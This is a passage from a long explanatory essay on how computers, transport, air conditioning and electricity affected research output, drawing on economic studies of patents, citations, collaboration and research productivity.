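The shift towards simulation was small in absolute terms. Simulation accounted for only about 1% of the classified research between 1951 and 1969, and methods for about 11%, but many papers used a simulation without being mainly about one. When Aldighieri and Malpassi sorted papers by their use of the computer, modelling and simulation made up 21%, about as much as plain numerical calculation.

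Citations are harder to use as a measure of quality when papers are about methods. A chemist who publishes a useful program may get a citation every time somebody runs it, whether or not it leads to a discovery. Papers that mention computers get more citations as methods and as the original source of a concept, and fewer as evidence for a finding. But Aldighieri and Malpassi estimate that these differences explain only about a tenth of the papers' advantage in citations.

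The advantage is about 20%, even compared with other work by the same authors on similar topics. Computer papers are also nearly 50% more likely to be among the most-cited 1%. This may be partly because researchers with only a few hours of computer time would probably use them on their most promising project. According to the March slides, patents were no more likely to cite computer papers than other papers, so the benefits may have stayed mostly within science.

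### Five fields with good records

The university study covers the arrival of a new tool. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, asked what happened in five fields as the tool kept improving. They collected records of how well computers did a job and how much computing power they used:

- **Chess and Go:** the Elo ratings of programs, from 1957 to 2019 for chess and from 1990 for Go.
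- **Weather:** the average error in temperature forecasts by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).
- **Protein folding:** how closely a predicted protein structure matched the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100, in a regular international contest.
- **Oil:** the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that found oil or gas.

For each field, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power, so that every tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to the same gain in performance. They then calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explains. The figure would be 100% if every program or forecast lay exactly on the line.

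| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Variation explained, comparing changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature three days ahead | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points | 85% | 18% |

Longer-range forecasts improved at about the same rate, and computing explains 73% to 92% of the variation in them. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. They argue that the same is probably true in much of science and engineering, where researchers often need finer approximations or have to repeat a calculation from many starting points.

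### Why exponential growth gave steady gains

NOAA's computing power grew by about 50% a year, but its forecasts improved by roughly the same small amount each year. The fitted line has the form

P = a + b · log₁₀(C)

where P is performance, C is computing power, and a and b are constants. If C grows by the same percentage every year, log₁₀(C) rises by the same amount every year, and so does P.

NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year (0.18 on a log₁₀ scale), and each tenfold increase cut forecast error by 0.33°F. That works out to a reduction of about 0.06°F a year, or 2.7°F over the 45 years from 1972 to 2017. The actual error in three-day forecasts fell by 2.8°F, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

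Chess is a simple example of why each step takes so much more computing than the last. A program searches ahead by trying every possible move, then every reply, and so on. If each player has ten possible moves at each turn, searching four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and searching six means checking a million. Each further move multiplies the work by ten, so a computer ten times faster can search only one move further in the same time, however fast the old one was.

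Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the boxes in all three dimensions gives eight times as many, and so takes about eight times the computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by the same rule would take almost 13,000 times the computing. Forecasters also run the model many times with slightly different starting conditions, because small errors in the initial measurements grow quickly. This can multiply the computing by another 50 to 100.

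This kind of improvement depends on computers continuing to get exponentially cheaper. If their price stopped falling, improving by another third of a degree would cost NOAA ten times as much as its present system, unless someone found a better method. Thompson and colleagues therefore expect progress in many fields to slow as Moore's law fades.

They contrast their straight lines with the usual assumption in economics that output rises with computing raised to some power, as in the cost-share rule. But their data don't clearly favour the straight lines. When they fitted a power law, it explained slightly less of the variation in chess, weather and oil, about the same in protein folding, and more in Go, at 63% instead of 49%. The two versions are hard to tell apart because the exponents are so small, between 0.02 and 0.11. With an exponent of 0.05, a hundred-million-fold increase in computing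 raises performance only two and a half times.

For chess, as in the CITP post, the distinction depends on the scale, because 242 more Elo points multiply the odds of winning by about four. Temperature is a better test, because a degree means the same thing to a farmer whatever the starting point.

### How much computing explains

Thompson and colleagues picked fields with heavy demand for computing. Programmers treated chess and Go as tests of their machines, and weather centres and oil companies bought some of the world's largest supercomputers. The results are weak evidence about a field such as archaeology, where ten times the computing may make hardly any difference.

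The percentages are also high partly because computing and performance both rose over time. Chess ratings since 1957 would correlate strongly with almost anything else that grew steadily. Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with changes instead of levels, to test whether performance jumped when computing did. The last column of the table gives the results. In chess, the share explained by computing dropped from 88% to 3%, and the gain from ten times the computing fell from 242 points to 93. In forecasts four to seven days ahead, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

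Computing may have helped despite this result, because year-to-year changes are noisy and programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. In Go, the gain was still 209 points. But the original percentages overstate what computing contributed on its own, because software improved along with the machines and fitting a straight line counts the gains from both as gains from computing.

Chess shows how much software can contribute. Thompson and colleagues mention evidence that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer could have played at the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. In 1996 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him in a game.

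For protein folding, we can partly separate the effect of more computing from that of better software. Thompson and colleagues' main estimate rests on only five programs, because few of the roughly 200 papers they checked reported how much computing was used. But they also had results from Rosetta@home, whose scientists ran the same software with more and more computing. On the hardest proteins, ten times the computing improved the match between predicted and actual structures by 3% according to the paper's text, but by about a tenth of that according to its table. Both figures are well below the 6.7-point difference between programs, so better software probably accounts for much of that difference.

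The oil figures are the least convincing. They cover only BP, because Thompson and colleagues dropped three other companies with missing or doubtful data. They estimate that each tenfold increase in computing raised BP's success rate by 43 percentage points, while the loss of easy drilling sites lowered it by 14 points a year. BP's computing grew by about 70% a year, which by their estimate would add roughly 10 points a year, leaving a net fall of about 4 points a year. Computing at BP also grew so steadily that its effect is hard to separate from the passage of time.

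The best evidence that computing caused some of these gains comes from the forecasters' experiments. Before asking for a new supercomputer, NOAA's scientists can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours on the old one and check whether the forecast improves. Nothing else changes, so any improvement must come from the extra computing.

None of the five measures counts discoveries. More accurate weather forecasts are valuable (Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that US forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year), but meteorologists may understand the atmosphere no better than before. Thompson and colleagues decided against using an idea production function because they were measuring performance. They measured how much better a computer did a fixed job, which is only part of research.

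A newer method can sharply reduce the computing needed to produce a good weather forecast. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), by Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a program called GraphCast. It learned from about four decades of weather records to predict conditions six hours ahead, instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. It produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single specialized chip, and it was more accurate than ECMWF's main forecast on 90% of the measures its developers tested.

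Extrapolating from NOAA's history would not have predicted how little computing GraphCast needs for each forecast. That history shows how much extra computing improved forecasts made with the methods of the time, not the least computing that a given accuracy requires. GraphCast still depended heavily on computers. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips, and ECMWF had produced the weather records GraphCast learned from by running a conventional model over old observations. Its forecasts need little computing partly because others had already spent decades running forecasts that needed far more.

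### What researchers paid for computing

Applying the cost-share rule requires knowing computing's share of research spending, which is hard to measure, as the early university computers show. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, about $15 million in 2025 dollars. Universities usually acquired computers through special grants, fundraising campaigns or gifts rather than their general research budgets. About half of the computers in Aldighieri and Malpassi's data were in shared centres that served the whole campus. A crystallographer could therefore use a million-dollar machine for hours without any computing cost appearing in her project's budget.

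For recent decades, the closest figure for computing's share of research spending comes from Besiroglu and colleagues, who put all equipment and software at roughly 4% to 6% of university research spending. The exponents that Thompson and colleagues estimated are similar in size. Under the cost-share rule, a laboratory that spends 5% of its money on computing should have an exponent of 0.05. The match is partly luck, because the exponent depends on where a scale starts. If chess officials added 1,000 points to every Elo rating, the exponent for chess would shrink even though nobody played any differently.

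It matters more whether computing's share of the budget stayed constant. Thompson and colleagues report long periods in which spending on computing in their five fields rose by orders of magnitude, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. They had prices only for chess and Go. In chess, the cost of the machines peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov and then fell. At NOAA, computing power grew enormously while staff fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. If computing's share of the budget rose as its price fell, a calculation that assumes a constant share would underestimate the gain.

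### Networks and collaboration

Computers also help researchers communicate. BITNET, an early network for universities, offered email and file transfer from 1981. It linked three universities in its first year and 225 by 1990, so economists can again compare universities that joined early with those that joined late.

In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied 270 American universities that published in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. For every possible pair, they checked whether the two universities published together more often once both had joined the BITNET network. Collaboration rose by about 40% on average. It did not change if only one of the two had joined, as we would expect if the network itself mattered. The increase also began only after the second university joined.

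Collaboration between top and middle-ranking universities rose by 133%, but collaboration between top universities did not clearly rise. The increase was largest when the top and middle-ranking universities were close together, like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide the work, with a well-funded laboratory running the experiments and colleagues elsewhere analysing the data. Researchers still needed to meet, so email was most useful to those who could also see each other in person.

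These large percentages start from a very low base, since only about one in 750 pairs of universities published a paper together in a typical year. Agrawal and Goldfarb say they cannot tell whether BITNET made engineering research more productive overall. They counted papers in a fixed set of journals with limited space, so a gain for one university could mean a loss for another.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) avoided this problem by tracking 3,771 individual American life scientists over 25 years. It recorded when each scientist's institution joined BITNET and when it adopted internet domain names. Women gained more than men, both in papers and in new co-authors. Scientists early or midway through their careers also gained, but older ones did not.

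With BITNET, scientists at middle-ranking institutions, and in some cases lower-ranking ones, published more. Those at top institutions published better papers rather than more of them. Ding and colleagues had expected women to benefit because they often had less freedom to move to another city for work. The published version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, covers 3,114 scientists and again finds that BITNET raised their productivity and gave them more co-authors.

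Some of the benefit reached industry. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors with ties to a university patented substantially more after the university joined BITNET. Most of the increase came from new teams, and the patents were closely related to science. Corporate inventors without university ties did not patent more, so a general boom in patents is a less likely explanation.

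Simple before-and-after comparisons are less reliable. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that the average distance between co-authors doubled from 78 miles in 1981 to 159 miles in 1999. Email spread during those years, but phone calls and flights also became cheaper, which made it easier to work with someone far away.

The networks helped in a different way from faster calculation. Email needs very little computing power, so once two engineers can send each other their data, a computer ten times faster would barely improve their correspondence.

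## What cars, air conditioning and other earlier technologies did for research

Cars, trains and aircraft made it easier for researchers to work together long before email did. A technology can help research this way without being a research instrument. Transport brings people, samples and equipment to a laboratory, and it spreads knowledge because people learn a lot from each other in person. Heating, cooling and electric light let researchers work through hot summers and dark winters and keep delicate equipment running. Early computers also needed cooling because their vacuum tubes ran hot.

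Machines that save labour also give a society more time and money for research. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the average American worked 60 to 70 hours a week in 1870 and works about 35 today, and tractors let fewer farmers grow the same amount of grain. This may be their largest contribution to research, but it is hard to trace. If a country always spends 2% of its income on research and its productivity doubles, its research budget doubles. Researchers' wages also roughly double, so the extra money buys more equipment but hardly any more researchers. The number of researchers grows only if a larger share of the population goes into research, which is easier when farms need fewer people.

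Economists have had more success measuring the narrower effects, especially those of transport.

### Highways and local inventors

By the 1980s nearly everyone in America travelled by car, but some cities had many more highways than others. *Roads and Innovation* (Agrawal, Galasso and Oettl, 2017) compares 220 metropolitan areas to see whether those with more interstate highway in 1983 produced more patents five years later. It leaves out patents held by universities and hospitals, so its results are mostly about inventors in companies.

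Governments sometimes build roads to revive struggling cities, so a simple comparison of cities could make roads appear to do little for invention even if they helped. Agrawal and his co-authors therefore used three sets of old maps to predict how much highway each city would have: the 1947 plan for the interstate system, the main railway lines of about 1898, and the routes of explorers between 1528 and 1850. Good ground for a wagon or a train is often good ground for a highway, so the maps predict modern roads fairly well. But explorers could hardly have chosen their routes to suit the industries of the 1980s. If cities with more predicted highway also produced more patents, the roads are probably the reason. The comparison also allows for climate, terrain and the number of inventors each city already had.

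Agrawal and colleagues found that 10% more highway led to 1.7% more patents after five years, or 2.4% more when patents are weighted by citations. The average city had 247 kilometres of interstate highway and produced 229 patents in 1988, so another 25 kilometres would have led to about four more patents a year. The 1.7% estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.3%. Separating each city's patents by field gives a more precise estimate of 2.4%.

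Companies that spend 1% more on research usually get about 0.5% more patents, so the highways increased patenting by as much as a 3.4% rise in corporate research spending would have. In Los Angeles, which had about 2,000 kilometres of highway, another 100 kilometres would have had the same effect as a $44 million research subsidy. Building 100 kilometres of highway through a large city costs far more than that, so the patents alone would not justify it. Inventors benefit from roads that commuters and freight companies wanted anyway, just as scientists may have benefited from computers that manufacturers improved for offices and homes.

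The roads seem to have worked partly by spreading knowledge. In Boston, the five busiest routes for citations between towns largely followed the highways. Across the country, inventors in cities with more highway drew on local work from farther away. The results held for inventors who had not moved, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. The effect was larger in cities where people lived far apart and smaller for large firms, whose inventors can learn more from their own colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that neighbouring cities lost patents as a result.

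*Roads to innovation* (Bottasso, 2022) took a similar approach in Italy, using Roman roads, and also found that regions with more motorway were more innovative. But both studies measure the effect of more road in places where people already drove, so they don't show what the car itself did for research when it replaced the horse.

### Railways and aircraft

Railways give better evidence of what happens when a transport technology first arrives. In *Making a Market*, Andersson, Berger and Prawitz (2023) found that patenting increased greatly in Swedish municipalities after the railway reached them. Most of the increase came from independent inventors, as more of them began to patent and those already patenting produced more. But a railway also brings customers and raw materials, so inventors may have been responding to a larger market as well as to new knowledge.

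Early jet airliners carried mostly people, which makes it easier to separate the effect of moving people from that of moving goods. A flight from New York to San Francisco took 11 hours in 1951 and 5 hours 35 minutes in 1966. In *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*, Pauly and Stipanicic (2021) used old timetables to find the fastest connections between American airports. Travel times fell by 29% on average, and by 41% between places more than 2,000 kilometres apart. About 90% of the change came from faster aircraft and 10% from new routes. Regulators controlled both fares and routes, so airlines had little freedom to favour cities where research was booming.

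Pauly and Stipanicic treat the knowledge within reach of a place as an input to invention:

new patents = (the firm's own resources and skill) × (knowledge access)^ρ

knowledge access = the sum, over all places, of (patents held there) × (travel time)^β

Here the exponent β describes how quickly learning from a place falls as travel time to it rises, so it is negative. The other exponent, ρ (rho), describes how much more a firm invents when its access to knowledge improves. Pauly and Stipanicic estimated β by checking whether company research sites cited each other's patents more as flights between them got faster. They then calculated each place's access to knowledge and checked whether patenting rose most where access improved most.

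*The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge* finds that faster flights raised citations by 2.4% on average, and by 6.9% between places more than 2,000 kilometres apart. That 6.9% is about a third of the total rise in citations over those distances, or 30% in a newer version of the paper. It implies that halving the travel time of a long trip would increase citations by about 9% (a β of roughly −0.13).

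The estimated effect on invention is far larger. Pauly and Stipanicic calculate that better access to knowledge raised new patents by 3.5% a year, nearly 80% of the actual growth. Over fifteen years, that adds up to 68% more patents. Access to knowledge can't have improved by much more than the 6.9% rise in long-distance citations. Each extra 1% of access would therefore have to produce about 8% more patents, which seems a lot to expect from a few extra conversations.

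Pauly and Stipanicic's results on regional differences are more convincing than their results on national growth, because their method compares research sites whose access improved by different amounts, after removing trends that affected a whole field of technology. Estimating a national total requires assuming that the same relationship holds for improvements that every site shared. Patenting grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster in the South and West than in the Northeast and Midwest, and they attribute 35% of that difference to jets. Air conditioning may account for some of the rest, since it made hot places more comfortable to live and work in.

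American universities were installing their first computers in the same years. If jets really produced 80% of the growth in company patents, computers and everything else would account for only the other 20%. The studies of jets and university computers can both be right, because each compares places or subjects that gained more with others that gained less. But the effects they found can't simply be added up to explain the whole postwar boom in research.

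Better transport doesn't help every region. Pauly and Stipanicic cite other economists' findings that steamships widened the gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, and that new highways slowed growth in outlying Chinese counties. Trade was probably the main reason in both cases. Jets, by contrast, mostly moved people, and places with few patents gained the most from them.

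### Cheap flights and joint papers

Ticket prices matter too. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) studied what happened when Southwest, a low-cost American airline, started flying between two universities' local airports. Fares on these routes fell by 17% to 19%, and the number of passengers rose by more than half. The researchers followed 758 pairs of chemists who worked at least 200 miles apart and published together at least once between 1993 and 2012. They compared pairs who had gained a Southwest route with pairs who had not yet gained one.

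Joint papers rose by about 66%, with a margin of error from 30% to 110%. Each pair of chemists had been writing about one joint paper every nine years, so the average pair gained roughly one more paper in fifteen years. The increase began only after Southwest arrived. There was no increase on routes that Southwest abandoned within two years, or when Catalini and colleagues assigned arrival dates at random. Some of the new papers may have replaced work that the chemists would have done with someone else.

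Cheap travel also changed what chemists worked on together. More of their joint projects were novel, needed specialized equipment, or combined skills from different branches of chemistry. Mathematicians, who rarely need equipment, also published together more after Southwest Airlines arrived, but the increase was only about 28%, and the low end of its margin of error is just above zero.

Cheap flights and the early computer network BITNET are easier to compare directly than most of these technologies, because economists measured joint papers in both cases. BITNET raised collaboration between pairs of universities by about 40%, which is within the range for cheap flights. But the BITNET study included universities that had never worked together, while each pair of chemists in the flights study had published together at some point. Both effects look less remarkable beside an experiment that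 Catalini and colleagues mention, in which a 90-minute meeting to share information made two researchers 75% more likely to apply for a grant together.

Like BITNET, cheap flights helped scientists outside the top institutions, especially strong chemists in weaker departments. But women, who had gained more than men from BITNET, did not seem to benefit from cheap flights. An email takes a few minutes, while a flight can take a whole day, so people with less freedom to travel may benefit more from a computer network than from cheap flights.

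### Heat, cooling and people's work

The effect of air conditioning on research is harder to see, because few records show which laboratories had it and when. Economists have instead studied how heat affects learning and invention, and whether cooling reduces the damage.

The largest study, *Heat and Learning* (Goodman, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2018), used the scores of 10 million American students who took the PSAT, a standard high-school test, at least twice. It compared each student's scores after hotter and cooler years, so differences in ability or family background between students don't affect the results. A school year that was 1°F (about 0.6°C) hotter reduced that year's learning by slightly less than 1%. One school day in the 90s Fahrenheit (about 32 to 37°C) reduced a year's learning by about a sixth of one percent, compared with a day in the 60s. Hot weekends and summer holidays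 had little effect, which suggests that the heat was disrupting lessons.

Students in schools without air conditioning lost 1% of a year's learning for each extra degree Fahrenheit, according to the published version of the study by Park, Goodman and colleagues (2020). Students in fully air-conditioned schools lost only about a fifth as much. In a year that was 5°F hotter than usual, students would therefore lose 5% of a year's learning in an uncooled school and about 1% in a cooled one.

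The evidence on cooling is weaker than the evidence on heat. Schools with air conditioning may also have more money and better teachers, and the data on cooling come from surveys of students and school counsellors. Goodman and colleagues therefore also looked at schools that added air conditioning. Later students there lost less learning in hot years than earlier students had, as one would expect if cooling was the reason. They estimate that air conditioning is worth about $2.1 million a year to a school of 1,000 students in a hot city such as Houston, mostly through students' later earnings. Few of those students will become researchers, and those who do will start work many years later.

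Inventors also seem to produce less when it is warm. Drouven (2025) and two colleagues followed inventors in the United States from 2000 to 2020 in a chapter of her doctoral thesis, *Environmental Dynamics and Interactions with Innovation*. One more day above 20°C during the previous three years reduced an inventor's patent applications by 0.12%, so thirty more would reduce them by about 3.5%. Widespread air conditioning made the effect smaller but did not remove it.

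It is surprising that the effect starts at a temperature as mild as 21°C, and the result also depends heavily on California. Perhaps some inventors spend fine days outdoors. *Too hot to reject* (Kovács, 2017) found from 8.8 million decisions that American patent examiners approve more applications on unusually warm days. This is less of a worry for Drouven's result because Drouven counted all applications, not only successful ones.

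Multiplying 0.12% by the number of warm days in a city would not give the value of air conditioning, because people in hot places have had time to adapt. Goodman and colleagues found that an extra degree harmed learning more in places that were historically cool. Cooling a workplace also solves only part of the problem. According to the University of Exeter's *Hot weather hits productivity*, output at a climate-controlled factory still fell by 0.83% for every 1°C rise in the temperature outside. Hot nights, which can disturb workers' sleep, explained some of the loss.

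### Steam, electricity and economic growth

Electricity lights and cools laboratories, and it has made many new research methods possible by powering X-ray tubes, centrifuges, electron microscopes and computers. To measure its effect the way Aldighieri and Malpassi measured that of university computers, economists would need a period when some universities had electricity and others didn't. But most American universities probably already had it by the time they were doing research on a large scale.

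Economists can more easily compare what these technologies did for the whole economy, using growth accounting, which applies much the same reasoning as the cost-share rule. According to figures Inference Magazine cites, steam added 0.2% a year to productivity for twenty years in the mid-nineteenth century and 0.38% a year for the next twenty, making the economy about 12% more productive in total. The largest gains came some eighty years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769.

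Electricity was faster. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, and electricity overtook steam as the main source of power in American industry in 1920. The largest effects on productivity also took about forty years to appear. Computers took about as long as electricity. Scientists and businesses had been using large computers since the early 1950s, and the gains showed up in the productivity statistics in the mid-1990s, more than forty years after the UNIVAC I of 1951. Computers seem faster if the count starts with the microprocessor, which came out in 1971. Electric light and the personal computer each took about thirty years to reach half of homes.

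Economic growth figures are a poor guide to which technology helped research most. Factories and offices often had to change how they worked before they gained much from a new technology, whereas scientists already had calculations waiting for the first computers. The figures also leave out research that never leads to a product, and the gains from a discovery can be counted under the industry that sells it instead of the technology that made it possible. If a chemist uses an electron microscope to develop a better plastic, the gain may be recorded as higher productivity in the plastics industry, not as a benefit of electricity.

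### Why the effects have no common scale

The table lists the main measured effects. None of them is a direct estimate of how much a technology sped up research as a whole.

| Technology | How it helps | What economists measured | Effect | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways (Agrawal and colleagues) | Inventors can reach more people nearby | Patents in a city after five years | 1.7% more for 10% more highway | Highways predicted from old maps |
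| Railways (Andersson and colleagues) | Move people and goods | Patents in Swedish municipalities | Large increase | Before and after the railway arrived |
| Jets (Pauly and Stipanicic) | Spread knowledge over long distances | Citations between distant research sites | 6.9% more for a 41% cut in travel time | Same pairs of sites as travel times fell |
| Cheap flights (Catalini and colleagues) | Let distant researchers meet | Joint papers by pairs of chemists | 30% to 110% more when fares fell by 17% to 19% | Before and after a cheap airline arrived |
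| School air conditioning (Goodman and colleagues) | Keeps students learning | Test scores after hot school years | About four-fifths less harm from heat | Same students in different years, in schools with and without cooling |
| Cooler weather (Drouven) | Keeps inventors working | Patent applications | 0.12% more for one less day above 20°C | Same inventors over time |
| Steam (Inference Magazine) | Frees labour and raises incomes | Productivity of the whole economy | 0.2% a year, later 0.38% | Growth accounting |
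| Electricity (Inference Magazine) | Frees labour and powers equipment | Productivity of the whole economy | Largest after about forty years | Historical comparison |

Joint papers, patents and test scores have no common unit. A citation shows that knowledge spread, but not that anyone discovered more. The studies also look at changes of very different sizes. A university's first computer let its scientists do calculations that had been impractical, while 10% more highway saved drivers some time in a city that already had roads. It would be fairer to compare the first computer with the first railway, or 10% more highway with 10% more computing.

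Most of the studies compare places, people or subjects that gained more with others that gained less, so they miss anything that helped everyone equally. If trucks made chemicals cheaper for every laboratory in the country, a comparison between cities would not show it. The study of university computers has the same limitation. The missed benefit could be largest for electricity, which eventually reached every laboratory.

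### Whether computers come out ahead

Highways and computing can at least be compared by how much research output grows when each increases. In the highway study, patents grew in proportion to highway length raised to the power of 0.17, so doubling a city's highways would increase its patents by about 12.5%. If computing takes 5% of a laboratory's budget, the cost-share rule gives it an exponent of 0.05, so doubling computing power would increase research output by about 3.5%. The same percentage increase therefore appears to raise research output more for highways than for computing.

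But computing has improved far more than roads have. In the earlier example, computing raised research output by 12% every five years. To match that with roads, a city would have to double its highways every five years. After thirty years, an average city that began with 247 kilometres of interstate highway would need about 16,000. The comparison is loose, since it treats patents as research output and takes the figure for computing from budgets, not from an experiment. But even if the true exponent for highways were twice as large, no city could build fast enough to keep up.

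The other technologies also ran out of room to improve. Gordon cites faster air travel as an example of progress that can happen only once. Once an office is comfortable all summer, a better air conditioner mainly saves electricity. In terms of the idea production function, these technologies raised the level of research output and then mostly stopped raising it further, while computers kept improving for decades.

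Single advances in computing have not had clearly larger measured effects on research than single advances in earlier technologies. In the subjects with the most calculation to do, universities published 10% to 15% more papers after getting their first computer, which is similar to the estimated gain in patents from doubling a city's highways. An early computer network and a low-cost airline had roughly the same effect on collaboration. The case for ranking computers above earlier technologies as aids to research therefore rests mainly on how long computers kept improving.

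Researchers also use these technologies together. The highways that existed in 1983 still helped inventors after the internet arrived. The highways' estimated effect shrank between 1983 and 2003, but by too little to rule out chance, and it stayed about the same when Agrawal and colleagues accounted for how widely each city had adopted the internet. Catalini and colleagues suggest that cheap communication made travel more valuable, because people who can easily work together remotely have more reason to meet in person. If they are right, some of the extra papers that followed cheap flights also depended on email, and email's benefit came partly from cheap flights.

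## Whether research as a whole sped up in the computer age

If computers kept improving for decades while researchers came to use them everywhere, research as a whole should have sped up. Economists have looked for this acceleration and mostly failed to find it, which gives sceptics an argument against computers:

1. Computing power per dollar has improved enormously since about 1950.
2. Researchers in almost every field use computers.
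3. A much better tool in such wide use should have made overall progress accelerate.
4. Overall progress did not accelerate.
5. Computers therefore did far less for research than the fall in their price suggests.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps of the argument. Those who think computers are special reply that research got harder at the same time, that the benefits take decades to arrive, or that statisticians fail to record them. Others accept the conclusion and attribute it to the tasks that computers cannot do.

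### The American productivity record

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American computing capacity grew about a hundredfold during the 1970s and 1980s, but output per hour of work grew more slowly than it had in the 1960s. Economists call this the productivity paradox.

The table gives average growth per year. The first four rows are the economist John Fernald's calculations, published by the Federal Reserve. The last row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) and isn't strictly comparable with the others.

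| Period | Output per hour | Part due to total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.2% | 2.1 points |
| 1974–1995 | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| 1996–2003 | 3.3% | 1.8 points |
| 2004–2016 | 1.3% | 0.5 points |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0 point |

Productivity grew fastest before most offices or laboratories had their own computer. It grew slowly while computers spread, then quickly for eight years, which many economists took as the end of the productivity paradox. After 2003 it slowed again, just as researchers got fast internet connections and cheap computing clusters.

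Total factor productivity did not grow at all between 1973 and 1981, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*. This slump probably had little to do with computers. Oil shocks hit the economy in those years, and better laboratory computers could hardly have offset them.

American business and government together spent about the same share of national output on research in 2015 (2.5%) as in 1970 (2.4%), according to the Federal Reserve. But the government's part of that spending fell from about 60% to 27%. If companies do less of the basic research that other people build on, this shift may have slowed progress regardless of how much computers helped.

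Productivity growth has recently picked up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour rose 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 but no higher than the average since 1947. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.1% above its level a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That first estimate may go up, because the Commerce Department has since raised its figure for economic growth in the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026).

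### Research productivity since the 1930s

The productivity record alone doesn't show how much research people were doing. Steady growth would be impressive if the number of researchers had fallen by half. Research productivity, the measure Bloom and colleagues use, accounts for the amount of research being done.

The measure of progress for the whole American economy is the growth of total factor productivity. The estimate of research effort is total research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Spending on laboratory computers counts as effort too. But if the same money buys a better computer, measured effort stays the same, so any extra discoveries raise research productivity. Research productivity therefore already includes whatever help computers gave.

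Research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or more than 5% a year. Cowen and Southwood (2019) calculate in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* that it halved about every 13 years. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in individual fields, including computer chips and most of the crops they studied.

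The factor of 41 makes no allowance for crowding among researchers. With λ at 0.75, research productivity still fell about 19-fold.

Cowen and Southwood accept that research productivity fell but think Bloom and colleagues exaggerate the decline. Many people counted as researchers now spend much of their time on teaching and administration. Others adapt known ideas to a particular company's needs. Long comparisons within fields also leave out the most productive new fields, such as social networks, which nobody was studying in 1960. But these corrections would have to be very large to change the result. If researchers today spent only half as much of their time on research as researchers did in the 1930s, the decline would still be about 20-fold.

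Cowen and Southwood are also puzzled that researchers' wages have not fallen along with their productivity. Part of the explanation may be that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages. A 1% gain in productivity is worth far more in a large economy than in a small one, so employers can afford to pay many more people to find it.

### Other ways to measure progress

Cowen and Southwood also collected measures that don't depend on national accounts. Most show growing totals but slower progress per person or in percentage terms:

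- **Life expectancy:** Americans gained 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and about 1.8 years per decade since 1950.
- **Crop yields:** Yields of the main American crops kept rising by about 1.5% a year, but for corn and soybeans this took more than 23 times as many researchers.
- **Patents:** Inventors take out more patents in total. But one index of breakthrough patents, based on their wording and later citations, reached a peak in the 1990s and then fell.
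- **Scientific papers:** The volume of scientific work has grown by 8% to 9% a year, doubling about every nine years.

Unlike the other measures, the number of papers did start growing faster, but this began before universities had computers. By the estimate that Cowen and Southwood cite, growth was 2% to 3% a year until the period between the world wars, and then 8% to 9% a year until 2012. Papers also take time and money to produce, so a rising number of them may mean only that society is spending more on science.

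Life expectancy is a better measure of results, but early gains came largely from clean water and fewer infant deaths, and a country can't repeat those gains once it has eliminated most infant deaths. Progress since 1950 may therefore have slowed because of the kind of illness that remained, rather than because medical research got worse.

Total progress can show whether research as a whole sped up, but not whether computers were the reason. The number of scientists worldwide has been growing by about 4% a year, which could raise the total even if computers had no effect. Only progress per researcher could show what better tools added.

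### Disruptive papers

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure whether discoveries were changing the direction of research. They studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They reasoned that if a paper replaces earlier work, later scientists will cite it without citing the papers it built on. If it only extends earlier work, they will cite both. The score is

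D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

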